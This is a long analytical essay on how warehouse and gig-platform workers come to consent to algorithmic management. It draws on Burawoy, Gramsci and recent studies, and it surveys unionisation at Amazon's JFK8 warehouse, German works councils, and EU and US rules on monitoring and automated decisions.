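Burawoy's machine operators knew what counted as 100 per cent, but couriers who work through an app have to guess at the rules. Some wait near a popular restaurant, and others vary the share of offers they accept in the hope of getting better ones. Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, argues that this opacity makes the couriers' work a different kind of game. Couriers compete to decipher the system, and while they do, they may accept it much as the operators did. But when pay changes suddenly or a dispute begins, the same opacity adds to their frustration. Minotakis concludes that consent under algorithmic management is more precarious than it looks.

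He draws on other people's studies of delivery riders, so the argument may not carry over to warehouses, where less is hidden from workers. A picker can often see her rate on a screen and ask her manager about it, but she has to work out how the system treats a break, a menu screen or a three-minute gap. Cheon's interviewees had pieced much of this together from online forums, which suggests that workers in an Amazon warehouse can see their rate but only some of the rules behind it.

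Minotakis also thinks some of the consent comes from outside work. People who use a watch to rate their sleep and exercise get used to treating an algorithm as an authority, and may then more readily accept an algorithm's rating of their work. He offers no data for this. But if he is right, hegemony no longer comes only from the factory, and companies unconnected to a worker's job help prepare her for it.

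### "My own boss"

Uber has told its drivers that they can set their own schedules and work without a boss, and many of them agree. Purcell and Brook (2022), in *At Least I'm My Own Boss!*, bring together studies in which Brazilian drivers valued not having a boss and North American drivers blamed their low income on their own failure to seize opportunities. The same drivers know that the app monitors them. In the research Purcell and Brook used, drivers had 15 seconds to accept a trip, often without knowing where it went, and risked losing their accounts if they refused too many. Uber has since begun to show drivers the pay in advance.

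Purcell and Brook explain how someone can believe both things with Gramsci's idea of contradictory consciousness, which comes from a part of the notebooks outside the notes on America. In his account, people absorb "common sense", a stock of ready-made ideas that mostly suit those in power, but also develop "good sense" from their own experience. The two can conflict so strongly that a person does nothing, a condition Gramsci called moral and political passivity.

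On this account, the driver has a reasonable wish to escape and is not simply a dupe. He may have come from a job with low pay, rigid hours and a manager who bothered him every day. The platform offers him an escape from the manager but keeps much of the manager's control. Purcell and Brook think Burawoy's hegemonic despotism leaves out the appeal of this escape, because it bases consent so heavily on the threat of job loss that little hegemony is left. They add Foucault's later work on how governments and other institutions encourage people to govern themselves, in this case as small entrepreneurs.

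They also distinguish workers' own games from gamification, in which the company designs the game. Lyft set its drivers challenges, with bonuses for completing a number of rides in a given time, and raised the targets as drivers met them. Sarah Mason, who drove for Lyft and wrote about it in 2018, stocked up on water and sweets for her passengers after her rating fell. She compared her experience to Burawoy's game, and said she felt a strong urge to play, apart from any money she might earn. But Burawoy's operators enforced a ceiling on one another's output. Mason had no such agreement with other drivers, whom she might never meet, and Lyft could change the game at any time.

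Contradictory consciousness can explain almost any driver's attitude, since contentment can be put down to common sense and anger to good sense. Purcell and Brook do make one testable prediction, however. They expect a collective, critical view to develop mainly among drivers who depend on the app for their whole income, and less among those who drive for a little extra.

### Fear, gratitude and regular pay

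In a rival account, *Prime suspect*, the sociologists Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova (2022) put less weight on games and beliefs. They argue that Amazon controls its warehouse workers through techno-economic despotism, which combines close monitoring and direction by software with a labour market in which workers can't afford to lose the job. A picker keeps up her rate because the scanner will expose her if she doesn't, and because she has rent to pay.

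The theory has the advantage of simplicity, and it fits much of what this report has described, including the written warnings that Amazon sent automatically to its slowest workers. But Vallas and colleagues do not claim that force explains everything. They found that Amazon also wins consent in three ways, according to the summary in *Coercion and Consent under Techno-Economic Despotism* (Miszczyński and Zanoni, 2025). It gives symbolic rewards that encourage people to see themselves as diligent workers. It benefits from workers' gratitude for being hired at all. And it presents promotion as a choice open to anyone who invests in the job.

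Miszczyński and Zanoni studied consent in the Poznań warehouse by interviewing workers and observing Facebook forums. They explain it with Marx's theory of alienation, which holds that wage workers lose control of their work and its products and become strangers to one another and to themselves. Marx also thought that wage labour could free people from older forms of dependence. In the Polish workers' accounts, the work was alienating, but it also made them sellers of their own labour, consumers, people who deserved respect and people with legal rights. They accepted the conditions because these gains depended on the job.

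Conditions at other Polish employers help explain why this might matter. In 2020 the national labour inspectorate found breaches of labour law at 68 per cent of the employers it checked, and 19 per cent had paid people late. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since inspectors may well visit the worst employers first. Even so, a company that pays on time can look good by comparison, however hard it works people. Gramsci had something like this in mind when he classed wages as persuasion, except that the wage need not be high, only better or more dependable than the alternatives.

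This kind of consent has little to do with targets. The worker may dislike her rate, find no game in meeting it and believe nothing the company tells her, and still think the job is worth having. If a better job opens nearby, she could stop consenting within a week.

### Two warehouses at the same pace

In two hypothetical warehouses, pickers average 280 scans an hour and face the same risk of dismissal for slowness. One warehouse publishes the target and shows each picker her rate, while the other hides both. Halfway through an eight-hour shift, a picker in each warehouse has made 1,100 scans. The picker in the first knows that she is 20 behind and needs 285 an hour for the rest of the shift, but the picker in the second doesn't know whether she is in trouble.

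None of the writers discussed this case, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories.

| Theory | Published target | Hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Burawoy's work games | Pickers play against the number and seldom question it | The game is hard to play, so the pace depends more on fear |
| Minotakis's opaque game | Much as Burawoy describes | Pickers compete to guess the rules, and turn on the company in a dispute |
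| Contradictory consciousness | Pickers blame themselves for missing a number they could see, or decide it is too high | Pickers fill the gap with ready-made ideas about effort and luck, or with suspicion |
| Techno-economic despotism | The pace depends on the scanner and the lack of other jobs | The same |
| Finelli's reading | Pickers treat the machine's demands as the meaning of the work | The same |

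Because both warehouses have the same pace by design, comparing their output would not help decide between the theories. A researcher would have to compare how many pickers leave, how many tricks they use, whom they blame for a warning and whether they keep hurrying once the warnings stop. It would also help to see what happened if a new employer opened next door and hired anyone who applied. Vallas and colleagues' account implies that both warehouses would have to demand less or pay more. Burawoy's implies that pickers in the open warehouse would be slower to leave or slacken, since they had been playing the game partly for its own sake.

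Casas Gonzalez's electronics workers strove for targets they didn't expect to meet, which suggests that people can work hard without a game they can win. One of Cheon's interviewees could see her rate all day and said it put too much pressure on her, so a visible score can frighten workers as well as absorb them. Fear of dismissal probably explains more of the pace in both warehouses than games do, because pickers have so little to win. Games better explain why someone already fast enough to avoid dismissal keeps looking for a cleverer way to stow ten books.

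Hiding the target also makes it harder for workers to resist together, an effect that none of the theories emphasises. Burawoy's operators could enforce a ceiling of 140 per cent only because they all knew what 100 per cent was. Pickers who don't know the target cannot agree to stay just above it, and they cannot easily campaign against it because they have no number to call unreasonable. Publishing a target may make workers more willing, but it also gives them a specific number to resist together.

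### From tricks to a union

Workers mostly use these tricks alone. Cheon and Erickson found little sign of collective action among their interviewees, and the closest example was the friend who walked over to scan an item. They suggest this is because the system measures each worker separately and because Amazon watches for attempts to organise and tries to stop them. People at isolated workstations who have to keep scanning also have little chance to talk.

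Workers in Poznań campaigned for higher wages in 2022, but no strike ballot had succeeded at any Amazon warehouse in Poland by the time of Miszczyński and Zanoni's study. This does not prove that workers consented, because strikes were hard to organize. Polish law requires a large number of workers to support a strike. Agencies employed about two-thirds of the warehouse's roughly 6,000 workers, and some workers commuted for two hours. The more active of the two unions had no paid staff.

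Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island in New York, got further. In March 2020 Amazon dismissed Christian Smalls, who had led a protest there about safety in the pandemic. He and other workers later founded the Amazon Labor Union without an established union's backing. Organisers talked to colleagues in the break rooms and at the bus stop outside, where scanners did not track their work. In April 2022 the workers voted for the union by 2,654 to 2,131, the first union victory at an Amazon warehouse in the United States. Amazon contested the result, and two years later the union still had no contract.

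A month after the vote at JFK8, workers at LDJ5, a smaller building across the street, rejected the same union by 618 to 380. Both groups worked for Amazon, and the union had just shown that it could win. But many of the LDJ5 workers were part-time, so they may have had less to gain from a contract or less time to meet one another. Neither close monitoring nor a shortage of good jobs can explain the difference by itself. Going along with the targets also hadn't committed the JFK8 workers to accepting them, since many who voted for the union had presumably been making their rate that same week.

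## Whether the method should be spread, reformed or fought

Workers at JFK8 responded to Amazon's methods by forming a union. In his note on high wages, Gramsci considered that kind of response as one side of a choice. Either Ford's method was "rational", and could and should spread to industry in general, or it was a "malignant phenomenon" that workers should fight through unions and legislation.

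### Rational or malignant

Gramsci restated the choice as a question about people's bodies. He asked whether society and the state could lead workers as a mass through the whole change, until the average worker was like the average Ford worker, or whether the attempt would cause physical degeneration and eventually destroy "all labour power". By this standard, a method that wears people out faster than society can replace them is irrational, even if it makes its owner rich.

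Gramsci answered that the method seemed rational, given enough time and a change in social conditions and habits. Employers and the state would have to temper compulsion, which he explained as self-discipline, with persuasion. He counted wages high enough to support such tiring work as a form of persuasion.

In the English translation, Gramsci writes that the method "should be generalised". The Italian, which Maltese quotes, is "deve generalizzarsi", and "deve" can also mean that something is bound to happen. Gramsci may have been partly predicting. He expected competitors to copy Ford, and if he thought the method would spread anyway, he had good reason to concentrate on the terms on which it spread. But he offers no evidence that workers' bodies could stand it, so whether it should be spread depends heavily on his conditions.

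### Discipline from outside and from within

Gramsci thought that workers in a new form of society could use "appropriate and original methods" to propose for themselves the balance that Ford imposed from outside. His example of self-coercion is Vittorio Alfieri, an eighteenth-century poet who had his servant tie him to his chair so that he would keep writing.

It is harder to see how a whole class could do this. Gramsci imagined a state in which no superior class puts pressure on the workers, and Maltese thinks he meant the Soviet Union. Workers there would have to acquire the new habits by persuading one another. Gramsci feared that everyone would praise the habits and nobody would practise them, which he called "totalitarian social hypocrisy". He thought only coercion could end it, and he described this coercion both as self-discipline and as something an elite of the class imposes on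 the rest. These differ, because if an elected committee sets the speed of the line, a worker who voted for a slower speed still has his pace set by others.

Leon Trotsky had tried to solve the problem by militarising labour. In 1920 the Soviet Communist Party adopted his policy, under which the unions could transfer workers like troops and punish those who refused as deserters. He wanted a system in which "every worker feels himself a soldier of labour". According to Maltese, Trotsky thought people were naturally lazy, and that although their laziness had driven progress by making them look for ways to produce more with less effort, it still had to be trained out of them.

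Gramsci thought Trotsky was right to want discipline in production and to connect it with everyday life, and he accepted that some coercion was correct in principle. But he rejected the military model as a "pernicious prejudice" and thought Trotsky's approach would inevitably have ended in Bonapartism, or rule by a strongman who stands above the classes. Maltese points out that when Gramsci revised the note in 1934, he specified that Trotsky's means of coercion were "external".

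The distinction between imposed and self-imposed discipline helps us judge Ford, who never claimed that his workers had designed the home visits. It helps less with a government that claims to be the workers, since such a government can call the discipline it imposes self-imposed. Trotsky also argued that Soviet coercion served the workers' own interests. Gramsci's editors mention the argument that Soviet labour policy under the five-year plans, after Trotsky's defeat, closely resembled the militarisation he had proposed.

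### Taylor in *L'Ordine Nuovo*

Gramsci's interest in a workers' version of Taylorism went back to his years in Turin. According to Maltese, *L'Ordine Nuovo* published the American writer Max Eastman's summaries of Lenin in 1919. Lenin held that Taylor's system harmed workers under capitalism but could benefit them under socialism. In 1913 he had called it a "scientific" system for squeezing out sweat. By 1918 he also saw advances in its analysis of physical movements and wanted Soviet workers to study the system.

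Pietro Mosso, writing as Carlo Petri, went further in a series of articles in the same paper. He argued that the technical side of Taylor's system did not depend on capitalism, and that it would work better under communism because workers would no longer have a reason to hold back output. On this view, the machinists at Midvale worked slowly because of who employed them, and would stop doing so once they ran the plant. Mosso compared a worker who follows the technicians' instructions to an athlete who puts up with boring, repetitive training. Unlike the worker, however, an athlete chooses the sport and can quit without losing the income that pays the rent.

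The paper was inconsistent about Taylorism. It admired the method as a science, but its factory councils depended on skilled workers, whose knowledge Taylor's managers were taking over. In a speech to young Communists in April 1922, Gramsci called the employers' preference for a man who functions like a device a struggle against the worker's intelligence. He also described how a factory tests workers and moves them up or down, and said that Communists wanted to apply this idea to every kind of work, manual and intellectual. Someone who believed that might not object to algorithmic scoring in itself.

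### Was Gramsci too favourable to the factory?

Mario Manacorda, whose 1970 book connected Gramsci's notes on schooling with those on Fordism, found the 1922 speech ambivalent but thought the notebooks favoured machine discipline. Maltese places this reading within a broader interpretation of Gramsci as a productivist, someone who puts the growth of production first. He cites Marco Revelli, Bruno Trentin and Alberto Asor Rosa as proponents. In this interpretation, Gramsci expected socialism to take over capitalism's techniques and use them more rationally, and he lost sight of the class interests built into them.

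Maltese replies that Gramsci never treats technique as neutral, because he always discusses it alongside wages, family life, education and the state. He also notes that, for Gramsci, even the most degraded physical work contains a minimum of creative intellectual activity, so nobody could fully turn a worker into a gorilla. Jackson, who takes a similar position, contrasts Gramsci with Georg Lukács, a Marxist philosopher who thought that rationalised work under capitalism corrupts people's understanding of society as a whole. In Jackson's reading, Gramsci wanted workers to reject the exploitation and cultural repression that came with the method, but not the method itself.

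Gramsci also believed that Italian workers favoured modern industry more than many Italian employers did. He writes in the notes that skilled workers in Italy had never opposed labour-saving innovations, and that before Fascism they had pressed for more modern industry "in their own way". This is a partisan account of his own side, but it helps explain why he did not think efficiency belonged to employers.

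Maltese is right that Gramsci cared about the conditions under which the method spread. But the critics have a strong point, because nearly all the changes Gramsci asks for are in workers and the society around them. He names no feature of the assembly line, such as its speed or the length of each task, that workers should redesign. He writes that they must find for themselves an "original", non-American way of living and turn today's necessity into freedom, but that too concerns how they live. This omission matters more for software than for Ford's line, since a manager can change a target by typing a new number.

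### Could everyone work like this?

Gramsci's standard gives different results for different parts of a warehouse system. Software that shortens a picker's route could spread to every warehouse without wearing anybody out. A fixed hourly picking rate could spread if the average person can keep it up for years, which Amazon's injury records give some reason to doubt.

Every employer could adopt a rule that warns the slowest 5 per cent, but workers could never all satisfy it, however fit and willing they became, because some would always be the slowest. Employers couldn't all hire only the fastest workers either. Taylor found that one man in eight in the pig-iron gang could keep up the pace he set. One employer can manage with such men as long as others hire the rest, but if every employer hired only the one in eight, the other seven would have no work. Selection therefore can't turn the average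 Ford worker into the average worker, which is what Gramsci meant by generalising the method.

Gramsci also thought persuasion was necessary, and he expected a great deal from giving workers some part in the discipline. A modest version of that claim can be tested.

### Does participation reduce the strain?

Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, asked whether monitoring does less harm where workers have a say. They surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 industrial organisations in south-west Germany. They report 391 questionnaires, although their abstract gives 365 workers. Workers marked which of 15 kinds of monitoring their company used, such as recording how fast they worked, and marked 5.7 kinds on average. They also rated their stress, satisfaction and engagement on scales from 1 to 5.

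The survey covered participation through supervisors who ask workers for their ideas and through elected works councils. Workers rated how well their works council protected their privacy. They also rated how much the company used the data to help them develop and how much it used the data to pressure them.

In simplified form, the test for stress is

S = α + β·M + γ·P + δ·(M × P)

where S is stress, M is the number of kinds of monitoring and P is participation. The coefficient δ shows whether the link between monitoring and stress changes with participation. If having a say protects workers, δ should be negative.

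Companies with more monitoring had more stressed workers. Each additional kind of monitoring was associated with 0.10 points more stress (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.18), so stress would be about half a point higher at a company with five more kinds. Monitoring had no clear link with satisfaction or engagement. In the table, δ stands for differences between companies.

| What might change the link with stress | Expected sign of δ | Estimate | 95% interval |
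|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor asks for ideas | Negative | −0.06 | −0.27 to 0.14 |
| Influential works council | Negative | 0.04 | −0.24 to 0.30 |
| Data used for workers' development | Negative | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.24 |
| Data used for control | Positive | −0.04 | −0.24 to 0.16 |

None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide because there were only 29 companies. The first three intervals all include −0.10. If δ were that value, one extra point of participation would cancel the whole link between monitoring and stress, so the study cannot rule out a large protective effect.

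Some results were the opposite of what Siegel and colleagues expected. In companies where workers thought the data served their development, more monitoring went with lower satisfaction and engagement. Workers in companies with a works council were also more likely to think that monitoring served to control them, with an average of 2.61 against 2.06 elsewhere. The study suggests that councils may give workers a more realistic picture of the technology than managers do. Workers whose supervisors asked for their ideas were more satisfied and less stressed, but this was true however much their company monitored them.

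The survey took place only once, so it can't show what caused the stress. It was also carried out under German law, which restricts monitoring more than the law in many other countries. And it tests Gramsci's claim only indirectly, because asking workers for suggestions is very different from letting them decide what the scanner records and how fast they should work. In two laboratory experiments published in 2001, monitoring did less harm to people who had some control over it. Siegel and colleagues doubt these results apply to real companies, where employees rarely have such influence. Gramsci's claim about discipline that workers propose themselves remains mostly untested.

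### Bargaining over the software

Workers could get some of that influence by bargaining. The stower in the earlier example met or missed her target depending on whether her break and the time the conveyor was stopped counted as working time. A union that negotiated the definition of working time could change that result without changing the scanner or the target. It could also negotiate the target, how long a gap is allowed, or who sees the figures.

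In Germany, companies must involve the works council when they introduce monitoring systems, and the council can block some changes. It cannot call a strike or negotiate wages. Siegel and colleagues found little support for critics' claim that works councils get in the way of new technology. Workers reported 5.8 kinds of monitoring in companies with a council and 5.6 in those without. These figures also don't suggest that councils keep monitoring out, and they don't show what the councils negotiated about its use.

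American unions sometimes bargain over what an employer may do with data. The Teamsters' national contract with the parcel company UPS prevents the company from dismissing a driver solely because of location data, unless the driver has been dishonest. UPS can still collect the data and ask the driver to go faster.

Bargaining is hardest for the workers who arguably need it most. Even a union that wins a vote may struggle to get a contract, as the one at JFK8 did. Many couriers are legally self-employed, and they may not know who the other couriers are. After an agreement at one site, the employer can also send more orders to another, which is the weakness Gramsci saw in American workers' organisations confined to a single factory.

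### Legal limits

Laws can cover workers who have no union. They can restrict the data employers collect, the targets they set or the decisions they make, or require employers to explain those decisions. The main measures in Europe and the United States differ in which of these they cover.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Four of 27 countries met the deadline of 2 December | Decisions and explanation |
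| French privacy ruling on Amazon | Fine reduced to €15 million in December 2025 | Data |
| EU AI Act, ban on emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 | Data |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed | Decisions and explanation |
| US state laws on warehouse quotas | In force in California since 2022, later in other states | Targets and explanation |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses have until January 2027 to comply | Explanation and decisions |

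The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the only one of these written for people who work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number in the EU at about 43 million. If a platform controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them. Companies must also give workers a private channel to communicate, and consult workers' representatives before changing the systems. This is the part of the directive closest to Gramsci's idea that workers should have a hand in their own discipline, though consultation gives them much less power than deciding would. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig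 workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers will also be able to contest decisions and have a person review the significant ones.

Most of this is not yet national law. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before the deadline, and *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) appears to identify Lithuania as the fourth country to meet it. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some of the late countries will weaken their existing labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries, as it did in 2025, when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

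Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch give good reasons for requiring a human decision. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had shut them out of their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Existing law can already punish companies severely. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

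However, a courier whose ranking falls may lose most of his orders without anyone suspending him. Companies may also put a subcontractor between themselves and their couriers. Germany's upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ their workers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this proposal in *Employees without Employers*. The directive does not protect pickers in ordinary warehouses, because their employers are not platforms.

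She has to rely partly on general privacy law, and a French case shows how far that law can limit monitoring. In December 2023 the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million for breaches of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It objected to three indicators in particular. One, called the "stow machine gun", flagged items a worker had scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart. Another flagged a scanner idle for more than ten minutes, and the third measured inactivity around breaks.

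Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* quotes the company calling the CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect". Amazon also said its systems keep work safe and efficient by letting it move trained staff between tasks when orders peak. According to SecurityWeek, it said the speed signal helped ensure that workers checked items for damage and stored them safely, and that the idle-scanner signal helped it find faults in the supply chain. It nevertheless promised to switch off the speed signal and to wait 30 minutes before flagging an idle scanner.

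In December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted much of Amazon's case. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found all three indicators lawful. It reasoned that the stow indicator detected errors and did not make anyone work faster. This is plausible, since the indicator flags people for going too fast. It would presumably also catch a stower who scans one of ten identical books ten times. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because ten minutes is a long pause. A worker who makes 280 scans an hour would make about 47 in that time. Ten minutes is also several times the limit that American workers described.

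The court left a fine of €15 million in place, mainly because Amazon had stored every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed them for so long. Keeping the data for only a week would make it harder for a manager to build a case against someone from old records, but it wouldn't change a picker's rate.

Warehouse-quota laws in American states deal with the target more directly. California's law requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota, and bars them from enforcing a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. In 2024 the state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to provide these descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon appealed and again denied having quotas. An employer that uses a relative target can publish the rule for setting it in advance, but not the resulting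 number.

State laws on automated decisions go less far. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has barred uses that discriminate. Rules from California's privacy agency require notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out, but only where software wholly or largely replaces human judgement. They would not cover a warehouse system if a manager genuinely reviewed each warning. In 2025 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. He argued that its requirements were too broad and would burden businesses using even harmless tools.

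The EU's AI Act has similar aims. It classes software as high-risk if it allocates work according to people's behaviour or monitors and evaluates them. Employers will have to inform workers about such systems and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them. The Commission's original proposal for the delay gave December 2027 as the latest date for such systems.

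### Banning parts of the method

The AI Act bans employers in the EU from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use software to detect whether an agent sounds angry, although it may analyse a customer's voice in this way. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so sensors that detect a sleepy driver are still legal. Counting how often someone says "thank you" also seems to fall outside the ban, because it uses only the words.

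The ban on emotion recognition is easier to defend than most would be, because the technology is of doubtful accuracy and an employer can run a call centre without it. A ban on scanning would be harder to defend, since Amazon needs to know where its stock is and customers want to know where their parcels are. Workers may also welcome some uses of individual records, such as showing that a colleague made a mistake or that a driver has exceeded the legal hours.

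A narrower ban could leave the scans in place but stop employers from calculating a score for each worker. The log could still show, without identifying the pickers, that picking in one aisle was 10 per cent slower than elsewhere. A company needs to know this if it wants to rearrange the shelves. Employers could fairly object that it would be harder to notice who needs training. They might also go back to older methods, such as speeding up the line and using spotters, as Ford did.
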